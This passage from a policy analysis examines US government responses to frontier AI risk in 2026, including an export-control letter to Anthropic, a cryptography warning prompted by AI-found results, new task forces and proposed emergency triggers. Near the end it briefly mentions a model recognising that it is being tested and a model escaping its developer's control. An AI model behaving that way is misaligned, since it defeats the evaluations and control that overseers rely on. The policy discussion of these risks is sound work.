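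The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world and models that had faced no export controls before.

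The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and reserved the right to reconsider. That decision doesn't show whether the original warning was sound. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, officials may have decided it was smaller than they had thought, or the burden of the controls may have become too great.

Under the decision rule, the measure's best feature was that officials could reverse it, but it probably wasn't very effective. It did nothing about American criminals, and if Anthropic was right about the other models, foreign attackers could switch to those. If the measure prevented a fifth of the possible loss, then with C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold would rise from 5% to 25%. C may also have been much higher than 1, because the measure shut out every customer. Officials may have had secret evidence that justified the measure, but outsiders could not check.

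Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe deployments. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a transparent, fair statutory process for doing so. According to Just Security, without wider safety rules, one-off private directives may be the Commerce Department's only option.

### The December warning on cryptography

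On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, messaging services and armies depend on it.

Part of the background is public. Anthropic had just released theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which should resist both ordinary and future quantum computers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company describes a quantum algorithm that would solve some of the underlying problems faster than known methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Although the algorithm is far slower than existing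 attacks on real keys, Anthropic says it lowers its long-term confidence in this type of lattice.

Unreleased Claude models found these results. Anthropic shared them with outside cryptographers and the US government before publication, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). So the developer told officials about a new ability of its internal models before any customer had access to those models. American law doesn't clearly require this kind of report.

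The agencies then assessed the disclosures together with the companies. They concluded, according to The Paypers (2026), that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat but that industry and government should speed up their upgrades, partly because criminals and foreign adversaries would eventually have the same capabilities. The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to accelerate their move to post-quantum methods. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publicly supported the advice.

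The public still doesn't know:

- which cryptographic systems the discoveries affect, and how badly;
- which companies made them, and with which models;
- when the companies told the government, and how long the assessment took;
- whether Anthropic's papers were among the disclosures.

There is reason to suspect that Anthropic's papers don't fully explain the agencies' call to upgrade encryption. The agencies referred to several companies, and the NSA's guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. Doubts about those standards would be a strange reason to tell everyone to adopt them faster. The NSA also tells operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that secure websites. A discovery about older cryptography could explain this, but Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken or weakened those methods, and none of them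 is approved for national security systems. In La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirms that he received a briefing on "a big deal" and can't yet give all the details.

Keeping the details secret protects systems that nobody has upgraded yet, but it also caused confusion. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. A bank's security chief could learn what to do, but not how urgent it was or which system to fix first.

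The advice was nevertheless easy to justify. An order that President Trump signed in June already required federal agencies to complete the change by 2035, and to finish the most important systems by 2030 or 2031, so acting early mostly means they spend the money sooner. Waiting is also risky. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and a new algorithm can't protect messages they have already copied. Even a low probability of a serious weakness would therefore justify hurrying, at least for information that has to stay secret for decades.

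### The clearinghouse and the Super Intelligence Force

Executive Order 14409 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to do some of this work permanently by collecting information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and it was due to be formed by 2 July. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, a clearinghouse could check whether other companies have reported it, alert the software's maker and warn the hospitals. The Congressional Research Service found the funding unclear, because the order relied on existing budgets and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse.

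Three of the clearinghouse's four agencies, all but the Treasury, issued the December statement. It is unclear whether the disclosures went through the clearinghouse. It may not have been suited to them, because a software maker can fix a flaw in its own product, but a weakness in a cryptographic method affects every product that uses the method.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the federal government should play. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report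 is due on 1 February 2027.

Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the group's charter directs it to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better ways to respond under existing authorities. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Force was concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. That limit matters because the June letter was a product of existing law. If the Force finds that officials need the power to halt internal use of a dangerous model, Congress would probably have to grant it.

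The Justice Department has since created its own task force, announced on 5 November, which is its main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Investigators may be useful after an attack, but prosecution is poorly suited to cases where a model exceeds its authority without anyone intending it.

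Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and coordinates AI policy, which shortens the path from a warning to the president. Holding both jobs also creates a risk that Betts would recognise. The Force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, so a warning that gave reason to slow down would pass through the official responsible for keeping that lead.

### Falling behind as a risk

Clayton answers that losing the lead is itself dangerous. He told the Wall Street Journal that "not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks," particularly those from adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them. President Trump has also resisted tighter rules, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), on the grounds that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that law enforcement can deal with people who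 misuse AI.

The risk that a pause lets a rival take the lead belongs in the decision rule as part of C. Suppose a long pause causes a direct loss of 1 and raises the chance of a rival taking the lead by ten percentage points, and that a rival taking the lead would be a loss of 30. C is then 1 + 0.10 × 30 = 4, and the threshold for acting rises to 20%, from the 5% obtained by counting only the direct loss.

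But the size of that term depends on the response. If the American lead is between four and nine months, a two-week hold on one model uses up little of it, while a year's pause by American companies alone could use up all of it. Many responses, such as repairing hospital software or replacing old cryptography, don't slow developers at all and make the country safer whoever is ahead. The argument is therefore strong against long, one-sided pauses but weak against early reporting, short holds and better defences. It also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. If a model escapes its developer's control, the lead is no advantage, because it only makes the leader the first to have the accident.

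### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Wasil and colleagues recommend written plans that specify which circumstances trigger an emergency response. The plans would include simple flowcharts and the telephone numbers of officials, AI companies and data centre owners. Agreeing on these before a crisis leaves less to argue about during one and makes favouritism harder. After the June letter, some people suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. Officials could have answered that suspicion more easily if they had published a rule in May that applied to every developer.

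Triggers can fail if a developer keeps its scores just below the threshold, a model recognises that it is being tested, or the next danger is one that nobody listed. Anthropic's threshold for faster research shows the risk of relying on a single number, since the company reported being below it when its central estimate was just under two. A trigger should therefore respond to the top of the plausible range as well as the middle, even though this will produce more false alarms.

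That is easier if the automatic step is cheap. The following triggers are illustrative:

| Trigger | Automatic step | Left to officials' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The plausible range for a research speed-up includes the company's threshold | Cleared officials get the unredacted evidence within three days | Whether to seek a hold on some internal use |
| A model takes over a well-defended simulated network | Owners of critical systems get early access to it | Whether to delay its general release |
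| Somebody copies a frontier model's weights | The company alerts the NSA at once | Whether to warn the public or confront a foreign state |

Officials who can weigh the circumstances still make the major decisions, but with better information and more time. The main objection is that they may be briefed and never decide anything, in which case the plan would protect nobody. Requiring them to decide by a set date and record their reasons for Congress would make it harder to let a warning lapse.

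Wasil and colleagues also want regular drills. A drill before June could have shown that a company with 90 minutes to shut out foreign nationals may have no practical way to do it except by shutting out everyone.
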